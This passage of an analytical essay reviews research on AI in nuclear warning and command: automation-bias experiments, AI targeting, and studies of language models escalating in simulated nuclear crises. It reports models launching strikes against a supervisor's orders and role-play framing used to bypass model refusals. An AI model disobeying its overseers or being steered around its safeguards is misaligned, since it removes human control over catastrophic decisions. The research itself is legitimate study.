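A learned system could also hide the kind of clue that exposed the fault in 1980, when officers distrusted the numbers partly because they made no sense. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A language model asked to summarise the messages of June 1980 might have turned them into a fluent account of a growing submarine attack.

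It is also uncertain whether AI would give leaders more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions. They noted that governments can gain time in other ways, perhaps with less risk. One way is to maintain forces that can survive a first strike. These participants also noted that there is no agreed method for comparing such options with AI.

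### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

A person who reviews a machine's output is a useful check only if they reject it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 trusted incorrect computer output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

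In the largest experiment on this in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A supposed teammate then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was correct. Some rounds included no advice.

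Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate amount changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence, since people who know a little about a technology often overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice question wrong changed over 25 per cent of their answers on AI advice, while those who got them all right changed 18 per cent.

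These differences are fairly modest, and few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

Kahn and colleagues separated good changes from bad ones. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for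 age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers for a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for an untested one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. The researchers classed about 45 per cent of trials in each group as rejections of correct advice, although their measure does not separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

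The researchers think training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it, because the two groups took the test three years apart and chatbots made AI far more familiar in between. The experiment also measured only whether people acted on bad advice, not whether they would fail to act because a machine gave no warning. The second error is the relevant one if AI filters out a real launch.

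People tend to stay alert during a quiz in which about half the advice is wrong, but a warning officer's software might be right every day for ten years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The cadets' 8 per cent may therefore understate the problem for a warning crew, though real crews train for longer and work in teams.

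### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already use decision-support systems to choose targets. In Gaza, the Israeli military used the systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that people had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack.

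If they are right, more of the responsibility lies with the commanders and less with hurried officers, but decisions may follow the system's output just as closely. Suppose commanders accept a system that is right about nine names in ten. A list of 1,000 names would then contain about 100 mistakes. Even an officer with several minutes for each name could find those mistakes only if he had information the system lacked.

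In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, the American counterpart of NATO's command software. Maven brought senior commanders the information for a decision in minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

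These figures show how fast information reached commanders, but not how long anyone spent checking it. AI Frontiers gave a figure of more than 10,000 targets in four weeks for the American campaign, which averages about 15 an hour around the clock. Many teams worked at once, and planners had presumably chosen some targets before the war, so this average is a poor guide to the time spent on each. The reduction in staff may matter more. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell must have done routine work that nobody misses, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

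On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. AI was used in the campaign, but that alone does not show that software picked out the school, and mistaken intelligence would have misled human planners too. But when fewer people handle more targets, they have less chance of discovering that a building is a school.

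### False confidence and overloaded leaders

Systems like Maven have no formal role in nuclear decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the project that Maven grew out of, thinks they could influence those decisions anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to forbid. He is more worried about AI in the intelligence systems, conventional sensors and planning tools around nuclear command. Errors could pass between these systems and give leaders false confidence in what they know, and those leaders might not realize AI was involved.

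Shanahan sees no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists workshop found AI already in these systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing, but it counted older software that follows fixed rules as AI.

The calculation for two sensors shows how an AI error could make a leader falsely confident in an alarm. With 5 per cent of faults shared and a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack, a joint alarm was real about 2 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis, a leader might reasonably put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, and the same alarm would then be real about 95 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is no crisis, but the leader believes an AI summary of intelligence reports that has mistaken an enemy exercise for preparation for war. The leader would be 95 per cent sure that a joint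 alarm was real when the chance was only 2 per cent. An inspector who examined only the warning system would find nothing wrong, because it would have worked as well as usual.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also calls for studies, before a crisis, of how AI in other systems could affect nuclear decisions. He reasons from how such systems connect, since there is no known case of AI distorting a nuclear decision in this way. Disclosure would take little effort and would let leaders know which of their sources might share a fault. But it could miss some uses, because an analyst may pass on a paragraph without knowing that a colleague got it from a language model.

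The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Their article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026.

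The last of these seems at odds with the usual reason for buying decision support, which is to spare people from reading everything, but both effects are possible. Software that reduces 500 reports to one page saves a leader time. But if every agency has such software, the leader may receive 20 well-written pages an hour and have no time to check any of them. Another program could reduce those 20 pages to one, which would end the overload but leave the leader dependent on one model's interpretation of the crisis.

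## What language models choose in simulated crises

A leader who relies on one model to interpret a crisis needs to know what that model tends to recommend. Nobody has published a record of a language model advising a government in a real nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from games. Researchers describe a confrontation, tell the model that it is a country's leader or adviser, and record which action it picks from a list. The games don't test whether leaders would follow the model's advice or give it authority of its own.

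### Two experiments from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of relations between eight imaginary countries, with one language model playing all eight. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The worst model was an early version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

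*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in a confrontation. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.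 Both sides moved at once.

The models chose from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. In this game, tactical nuclear weapons hit military targets, while a strategic attack destroys the enemy's capital and other cities.

| Part of the ladder | Number of options | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
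| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 | |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Full-scale ground assault |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | Move tactical weapons forward |
| Nuclear strikes short of all-out war | 3 | 450 to 725 | Strike one military target |
| Threats of strategic attack | 2 | 850 and 950 | Target cities and demand surrender |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack the capital |

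Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an option at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. The program told the model about the replacement but showed its opponent only the more aggressive action, which is much what a government would see after a malfunction on the other side. At 10 per cent per move, ten such moves give a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

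The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, with accidents included.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher (125+) | 450 or higher | Strategic threat or higher (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Strategic war broke out three times, twice by accident. In the two accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, in a scenario that described an enemy about to strike first. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the accidents could only make an action more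 aggressive. The objection is fair because a real malfunction can also stop an order from getting through.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2 but hardly changed Claude's average level of escalation. Nine games had no deadline and twelve ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for nuclear use, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, though he cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training data. He also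 acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines. In one of them, the instructions stated that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered", which might have changed the model's choices even without a deadline.

### What the figure of 95 per cent counts

News reports of the study mostly repeated the figure of 95 per cent, but they disagreed about what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the figure for threats in its headline and for tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported a detonation in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 per cent, close to the average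 of the three models' separate rates.

In Payne's paper, both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). At least one side reached 450 or higher, which he describes as tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent. The one exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

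The second count overstates how often a model decided to use a nuclear weapon. It includes the two threats of strategic attack, at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is detonated. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat when no one had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the 20 games may have had no nuclear strike. The count also includes moves that the program escalated by accident. Payne does not report how many games would still count if these threats and accidents were excluded, but it is probably still a majority.

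The figure is also a count of games, so a game with one strike in 40 turns counts the same as a game with a strike on every turn. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose 450 or higher in no more than 11 per cent of its actions.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that counts individual answers instead. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country builds them. Unlike Payne, the researchers used real countries. They put different states in the same situation and added sentences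 that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

The escalation questions had five possible answers: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. A model picking at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time. The tested models did so less often, from 8 per cent of the time for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were nuclear threats. All the models chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

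This looks much more reassuring than Payne's result partly because it is a rate per answer, and a low rate per answer can become a high rate per crisis if the model has to answer many times. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions per game. At the highest rate in the benchmark, a 1.9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike per decision, about 46 per cent of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.981³²). Events in a real crisis also build on earlier ones, which a set of single questions cannot reproduce.

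Across all models, the rate of nuclear threats and use varied widely with the country in the prompt. It was 31 per cent when North Korea was deciding, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. A planner using a model to predict North Korea's next move might want this difference, but the study cannot show whether 31 per cent is too high.

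The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

These contradictions cluster in certain prompts. DeepSeek threatened nuclear force in about 20 per cent of its answers. If the chance had been the same on every prompt, about 67 per cent of prompts would have produced a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers, but only 42 per cent did. So DeepSeek was fairly predictable in many situations and close to random in others. The unpredictable situations are probably the difficult ones, where a leader would most want advice.

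### Wording, language and settings

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether pressure in the prompt changed the answers. In one version, they added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

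The language of the prompt can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose rival had no nuclear weapons. The models saw nine rounds of a growing conflict and chose the last move. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions mentioned neither civilians nor morality. Touchent asked each question 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and in Japanese.

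| Model | Losing without a launch | Neither side ahead | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, then 43% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, then 90% | 93%, then 17% | 40%, then 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, then 0% | 33%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 53%, then 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 93% | 100%, then 97% |

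The language a model reasons in seems to affect its choices more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in English, it launched 93 per cent of the time in the scenario where it was already winning. When he told it to reason in Japanese about the same prompt, the rate fell to 37 per cent. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns and lost lives. Touchent suspects this comes from Japanese writing about the atomic bombings, but he had no access to the training data to check.

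Models were not always more restrained in other languages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was already winning, it launched in 53 per cent of the English runs but in all of the French and Portuguese ones. The instruction to reason in English was enough by itself to raise Claude Sonnet's launch rate substantially from 40 per cent. An official who added such an instruction to make the reasoning easier to check would have no reason to expect more recommendations to launch.

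Users can exploit this sensitivity to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried measures that need no technical skill. These included lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and asking the model to write down ways to reduce the risk before it acted.

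| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for a plan that balances aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With no changes, the countries took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions each per game, or about six in total over ten games. When asked for ways to de-escalate, they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

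Their results are encouraging but support a narrower conclusion. Every version of the game still escalated over the 14 days, and the researchers tested only one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate might recommend them even when a threat would have prevented an invasion. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the escalation score, a different 50 words might raise it just as much, whether or not the writer intends it.

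### Whether more capable models escalate less

The experiments do not show that better models are reliably more restrained, so improvements in AI may not solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a 2025 study of twelve models newer than those in Rivera's game, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. More reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

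Touchent's results for three Claude models show no simple relationship between capability and how often a model launched. Opus, the largest, never launched in English unless it was losing, which was more restrained than Haiku, the smallest. But when losing, Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs and Haiku in 10 per cent. Sonnet, the middle model, launched more often than either of them in all three situations.

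Models in Touchent's game are also told to win, so restraint means disobeying an instruction. A model that is better at working out the best move and following orders should launch more often, so a high launch rate could be a sign of skill. Jensen and colleagues found a similar problem with consistency, which people usually take as a sign of quality. Of their eight models, Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

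The best evidence that the situation can matter more than the model comes from GPT-5.2, which all three of the recent nuclear studies tested. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation answers. In Payne's games, it went from passive to extremely aggressive when there was a deadline. A ministry that had read only one of these studies would badly misjudge how the model could behave in other situations.

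### What role-play and fixed menus can show

The rules of these games made escalation attractive. In Payne's game, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side with enough territory won. A state could win with a nuclear strike on the other's cities, and only a simultaneous strategic attack by both sides counted as mutual destruction. These rules help explain why the models refused to make concessions, since a concession usually gave up points. Real leaders also care about staying in power, but unlike the models, they would have to live in the country that the retaliation hit.

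Role-play can also bypass a model's refusals. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore leave out refusals that a real user might have met. But a headquarters that wanted planning help might also avoid the refusals, either by the same method or by ordering a version of the model without them.

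Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data on the models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising, given what models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. The training texts seldom include governments' private doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

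Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to compare with the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises, three of them about international conflicts. Students and models both chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, so some escalation is normal in such exercises, even for people. The best models matched the students' choices about 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but no model matched them more than 33 per cent of the time in the second. However, students are not heads of government, and the study did not test whether their choices were wise.

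Solopova and colleagues also found that the models justified their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became harsher. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 similarly described several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A busy reader could easily conclude from the tone of such advice that it is cautious.

Fixed menus also distort the results, though perhaps less than expected. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where they attached conditions to cooperation. The researchers compared each of the 40 alternatives that models proposed with the same model's usual answers. At least one of two reviewers found a match for 28 of them. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were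 more forceful. The menus may therefore make models look slightly more aggressive than they are. They also leave out some of the most useful suggestions an adviser can make, such as sending a private message or waiting for more information.

The experiments are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, but they are much better evidence that its recommendations can change for reasons a user would not notice. The same could happen in a real command system, which would also feed the model text and whose designers would also have to choose the language, instructions and settings.

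### Unstable answers and close links

The harm an unstable answer can do depends on what people do with it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five for a certain crisis. An analyst who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of receiving that recommendation and no sign that the model would usually answer differently. If he asks five times and follows the majority, and the runs are independent, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. He will also see any conflict between the answers, which is a good reason to consult someone else. These checks take only a few minutes, but he needs that time and the authority to hold the answer back.

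Repeated queries increase the risk when a model is more closely linked to action. Software might, for example, consult a model every minute and raise the alert level of nuclear forces as soon as one answer recommends it. If one answer in 100 does so, the chance of an alert within an hour is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The same model would be almost harmless if an officer read all 60 answers together, because about 59 would recommend waiting and one would recommend raising the alert.

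Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more repeatable, but not necessarily right. It can also hide that a case was close, because two officers who separately ask the model the same question will no longer get different answers and debate them.

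## How opposing forces become coupled to each other

When a country raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, its rivals usually notice. They cannot tell whether a commander's judgment or a language model's error led to the order, and they may raise their own alert level in response. A government can therefore be endangered by a link between its forces and a rival's that it did not build and cannot remove. An inspector who traced every connection between the first country's AI systems and its weapons would miss this link, because it runs through another state's sensors and rules.

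### Alerts that feed each other

The political scientist Paul Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, argues that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become a single system by the 1980s. Each side's sensors detected the other's military moves and relayed them to commanders almost immediately. He compares this with the summer of 1914, when the mobilisation plans of Europe's armies triggered one another. Nothing malfunctioned, but the plans could only move a country towards war. In its review of Bracken's book on nuclear command, the New York Review of Books describes how Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, to avoid giving Germany an excuse to join in. The general in charge was horrified, because a partial call-up would have wrecked the plans for a full one, and the tsar ordered full mobilisation.

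Bracken's account of an incident in April 1978 shows one complete cycle:

1. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, where they could have hit bomber bases or Washington with very little warning.
2. The US Navy's underwater listening network tracked them.
3. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved the aircraft to other airfields, to show the Soviets that it had seen the submarines.
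4. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this almost at once.
5. The submarines went back to their usual patrol areas.

In a crisis, the third step might have looked like preparation for bombing the Soviet Union. Moscow might then have sent more submarines to sea instead of withdrawing two, and the United States would have had a new threat to respond to.

Such a cycle dies out if the product of the two countries' reactions is less than one. Suppose country A answers each rise in B's alert with a rise *a* times as large, and B answers each rise in A's with a rise *b* times as large. If A starts by raising its alert one unit, its total rise is 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) when *ab* is less than one. A ends up about 1.3 units higher if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and about 5.3 units higher if both are 0.9. If *ab* is more than one, the alerts grow until the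 forces reach their highest level. This can happen even if A reacts by only 0.7, because if B reacts by 1.5, the product is 1.05. A can stop the growth on its own by reducing its reaction to 0.5, which lowers the product to 0.75.

AI that detects the other side's moves sooner would shorten each round, though it would not by itself change *a* or *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1.1, the two countries' moves double in size in just under four rounds. The leaders have most of a day to telephone each other before that happens if a round lasts six hours, but only about 36 minutes if it lasts ten minutes.

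Bracken also worries about coincidences. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters received four reports that seemed to confirm each other because they arrived together: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise.

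Wider surveillance makes it more common for several false reports to arrive on the same day. If a headquarters watches for ten kinds of suspicious event, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false report on any day, four or more will coincide about once every 970 days. With 20 kinds, this happens about once every 63 days. Software could help by accounting for these chance clusters, but it would make things worse if it treated every cluster as a pattern.

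There is fairly little evidence for runaway alerts. In Bracken's account, only the 1914 spiral ended in war, and both sides backed off in the 1978 incident. His case rests mainly on how a full alert removes checks that normally dampen overreactions, but nobody has seen two nuclear powers on full alert against each other for long. More countries are also involved now, and Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, counts the command systems of at least eighteen, nine of them nuclear-armed.

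### Attacks on shared sensors

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear policy analyst James Acton identifies three ways this could turn a conventional war nuclear. A country that loses shared sensors may believe its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. It may fire because it fears it will soon be unable to retaliate. Or, if it has plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are launched, it may worry that it will lose the chance without the sensors.

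The attacker may not intend any of this. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls strikes on shared equipment "incidental attacks" when they are meant only to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. He thinks they are becoming more likely and more harmful because conventional weapons can now reach more of this equipment, the United States has cut back on spares, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans all envisage attacking it.

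AI planning software could easily propose a strike on a nuclear early-warning satellite. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. If those defences were working well in a war, an enemy commander might ask his software which targets to hit so that more missiles get through, and it could put a warning satellite at the top of the list. That answer would be correct, and the strike would probably kill nobody. But the software would not account for the satellite's nuclear role unless someone had entered it, and an officer approving dozens of targets that day might not think of it either.

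American officers would then see a gap in their view of the enemy's missile fields. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, wrote that the United States would soon depend on six satellites to detect an attack. A former head of US space command had said that losing even one could end continuous coverage of all possible launches.

How alarming the loss seems depends on what the officers know about conventional war plans. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an enemy doing so would attack the satellites 90 per cent of the time. If officers think a conventional attacker would do this only 1 per cent of the time, they will put the chance of a coming nuclear strike at about 48 per cent. If conventional attackers actually do it 30 per cent of the time, the right figure is about 3 per cent. Acton's simplest remedy,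 teaching armed forces about the problem before a war, could therefore do a lot of good for very little money. But it would not bring the satellite back, and officers could still fear being blind.

AI may also create new entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) describes how armed forces now pool data from conventional and nuclear sensors in a few large centres, where AI can analyse it together. The loss of one sensor then matters less, but each centre becomes a tempting target even in a limited conventional war. Drawing on network theory, the article predicts that a network with a few large, shared centres carries the highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use, but this hypothesis is untested in war.

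Some analysts doubt that entanglement is so dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that countries have attacked systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war. Leaders may also avoid attacking such systems because the risk is too great.

Recent wars offer some support for this view. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow.

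The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan held back, which is encouraging but only one case. The AI probably made little difference to the danger, since a missile with older guidance would have arrived just as quickly.

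### Submarines and mobile missiles that seem easier to find

Many states hide some of their nuclear weapons in submarines or on mobile trucks so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that AI could help conventional forces find and destroy these weapons. The owner might then launch first in a crisis, or adopt launch on warning, to avoid losing them. This risk can arise even if neither side uses AI in nuclear command, because the owner only has to believe that a program searching satellite images can find its trucks.

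According to SIPRI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued in a 2024 report that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines, and recommended mobile land-based missiles as a remedy. Livermore designs nuclear warheads, so it has some interest in arguing for new weapons. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly worry about AI tracking their mobile launchers, the same kind of weapon Livermore recommends.

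Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which describes another way to search for nuclear forces. AI could use data from phones and other devices to work out the routines of the people who look after these forces. If a launcher's crew carry phones, the launcher is harder to hide, even under a camouflage net.

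However, finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it. If an attacking missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a truck carrying the launcher at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square kilometres by then. The attacker has to track the truck until the missile lands, despite cloud, tunnels and decoys.

The attacker also has to succeed against almost every launcher. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and the results were independent, it would destroy all the launchers in a force of ten about 60 per cent of the time. For a force of 100, the chance of destroying them all falls to 0.6 per cent, and about five would survive on average. SIPRI likewise expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, and smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea to be more vulnerable. Large numbers would protect a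 state less if all its launchers shared one weakness, such as a distinctive radio signal that an AI system had learned to recognise.

Shaw and colleagues mention the drone attacks on five Russian air bases in June 2025, which reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. These attacks do not settle the question, because hitting bombers at known bases is far easier than following a submarine for weeks.

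Acton has long held that the United States could not deprive Russia or China of the ability to retaliate. But the United States openly plans operations to limit the damage those countries could do, and he suspects political leaders may not understand how poorly these operations would probably work. Russian and Chinese leaders might also be unsure how well they would work.

A country's beliefs about its rival's AI may therefore matter as much as what that AI can do. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of specialists thought AI analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. The resulting RAND paper advises planners to consider the perceived potential of such tools "whether they exist or not". These tools are harder to assess than the size of a rival's submarine fleet, because a government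 cannot inspect the software its rival uses to find submarines.

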